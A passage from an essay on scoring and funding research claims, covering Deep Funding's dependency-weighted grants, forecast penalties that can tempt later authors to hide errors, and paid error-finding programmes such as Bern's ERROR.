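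Open-source software has a similar problem with credit, because popular programs rely on other people's work. Deep Funding, an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tries to use a map of these dependencies to divide grants among projects. The paper *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a design in which each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for the share of credit one project owes another. AI models and traders bet on what a jury would decide, and the jury checks only some of the links.

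*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* explains how the round would divide $350,000 among projects. A project with 10% of the total weight receives $35,000. If the market puts its originality at 80%, it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to the projects it depends on.

The weights are hard to estimate. Allan Niemerg, who built the jury's software, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors in a trial disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects deserved more. One juror rated a project 999 times as valuable as another, and combining that answer with the rest gave the project about a quarter of all the money. Busy experts also had little reason to take part, and only about 20 jurors from a public launch finished the process.

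Deep Funding penalizes people for misjudging value, not for writing software that turns out to be faulty. Traders lose money if they predict the jury badly, and people who propose a new project can lose a deposit if it proves too unimportant to include.

Passing penalties back to earlier work with the weights used for credit would often penalize the wrong people. In the chemistry case, the order in which a script read its files caused the whole error but deserved almost no credit for the discoveries. Authors would also have a reason to misstate how much they relied on earlier work, understating it if they expected credit and overstating it if they expected a penalty. With one fixed weight for both, these incentives would oppose each other, but they would cancel only if the expected credit and penalty were equal.

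A dependency graph is more useful for finding out who needs to know about an error, and it may be cheap to build. Niemerg used an AI agent to check 13,099 listed dependencies by searching the projects' code. The check took hours, cost about $10 to $15 and showed that most of the dependencies were indirect or unused. For the rest, a model judged how much would break without the dependency and how hard it would be to replace. Those judgments are closer to what a scorer needs than shares of credit are. An agent could check alignment papers that share code in the same way, though it would have more trouble tracing a dependence that exists only in a paper's argument.

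### When later authors defend the claim

Later authors often have the best chance of finding an error because they use the original method on new problems. But a penalty for dependent work can give them a reason not to report it. Suppose Leo finds in 2028 that correct answers leaked into the probe's training data, which convinces him that the probe will fail and that X has only a 20% chance of being true. His expected Brier penalty if somebody tests X is 0.65. If he reports the leak, somebody will certainly test X. If he stays silent, there is a 40% chance of a test, and X counts as true if nobody tests it.

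| | Expected penalty if Leo reports the leak | If he stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| One paper that asserts X | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Five such papers | 3.25 | 1.33 |

The more papers Leo has built on the probe, the more he gains by defending it. If the penalty also grows with the number of dependent papers, the original authors have the same motive. A false claim can then have dozens of defenders who review one another's work. The low correction rate in medicine doesn't show that this happens, since most of the reviewers there may not have known about the retractions.

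Priya has no such motive. If the probe fails, her claim is void, so she loses nothing by reporting the leak. A later author who publicly gave the probe 70% would even gain 1.10 under the split log score if it failed. A funded test of X would remove Leo's motive as well, because he could no longer prevent the test by staying silent.

A scorer can also let later authors change their forecasts. Suppose Leo published in 2027 and lowers his forecast for X from 90% to 20% after a year, and the scorer weights each of the three years until the test equally. If X is false, his penalty is a third of 0.81 plus two-thirds of 0.04, or 0.30, instead of the 0.81 he would get for staying at 90%. The old forecast still counts for the time he held it, so he can't escape the whole penalty by changing his mind on the last day.

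### Paying people to find errors

Ruben Arslan, a psychologist, once put up an anonymous form for reporting errors in his papers. He recalls in *Bug Bounty Program* that it brought only one report, which led to a published correction. He then offered to pay people who found errors, as software companies do for security flaws.

ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, does this for other people's papers. According to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, reviewers can earn a bonus of up to 2,500 Swiss francs, depending on how serious the errors are. The authors get 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, the programme also aims to estimate whether finding the errors is worth the cost.

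When The Transmitter published *Bounty hunting for blunders*, the programme had finished one review, of a 2018 paper, and had 12 others under way. At a later count, it had finished nine of the 100 reviews it planned to do in four years. Many of the reviewers it approached declined or stopped replying.

Two features of ERROR would need to change for safety claims. ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree, so authors who suspect a serious error can refuse. A scoring system could require them to agree to review when they register a claim. The second 250 francs also gives authors a small reason to argue that an error is minor. Paying them to admit a serious error would be better, since they rarely do so now. Lu and colleagues found that authors had reported the problem themselves in only 21.9% of 1,423 retractions.

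Later authors should be able to claim the same bounty. If Leo reports the leak, he loses 0.38 points for each paper he has built on the probe, so the bounty has to exceed 1.9 points if he has written five. Because one person with AI agents could submit hundreds of doubtful reports, the scorer could also ask for a small deposit with each report and return it if the report was made in good faith.
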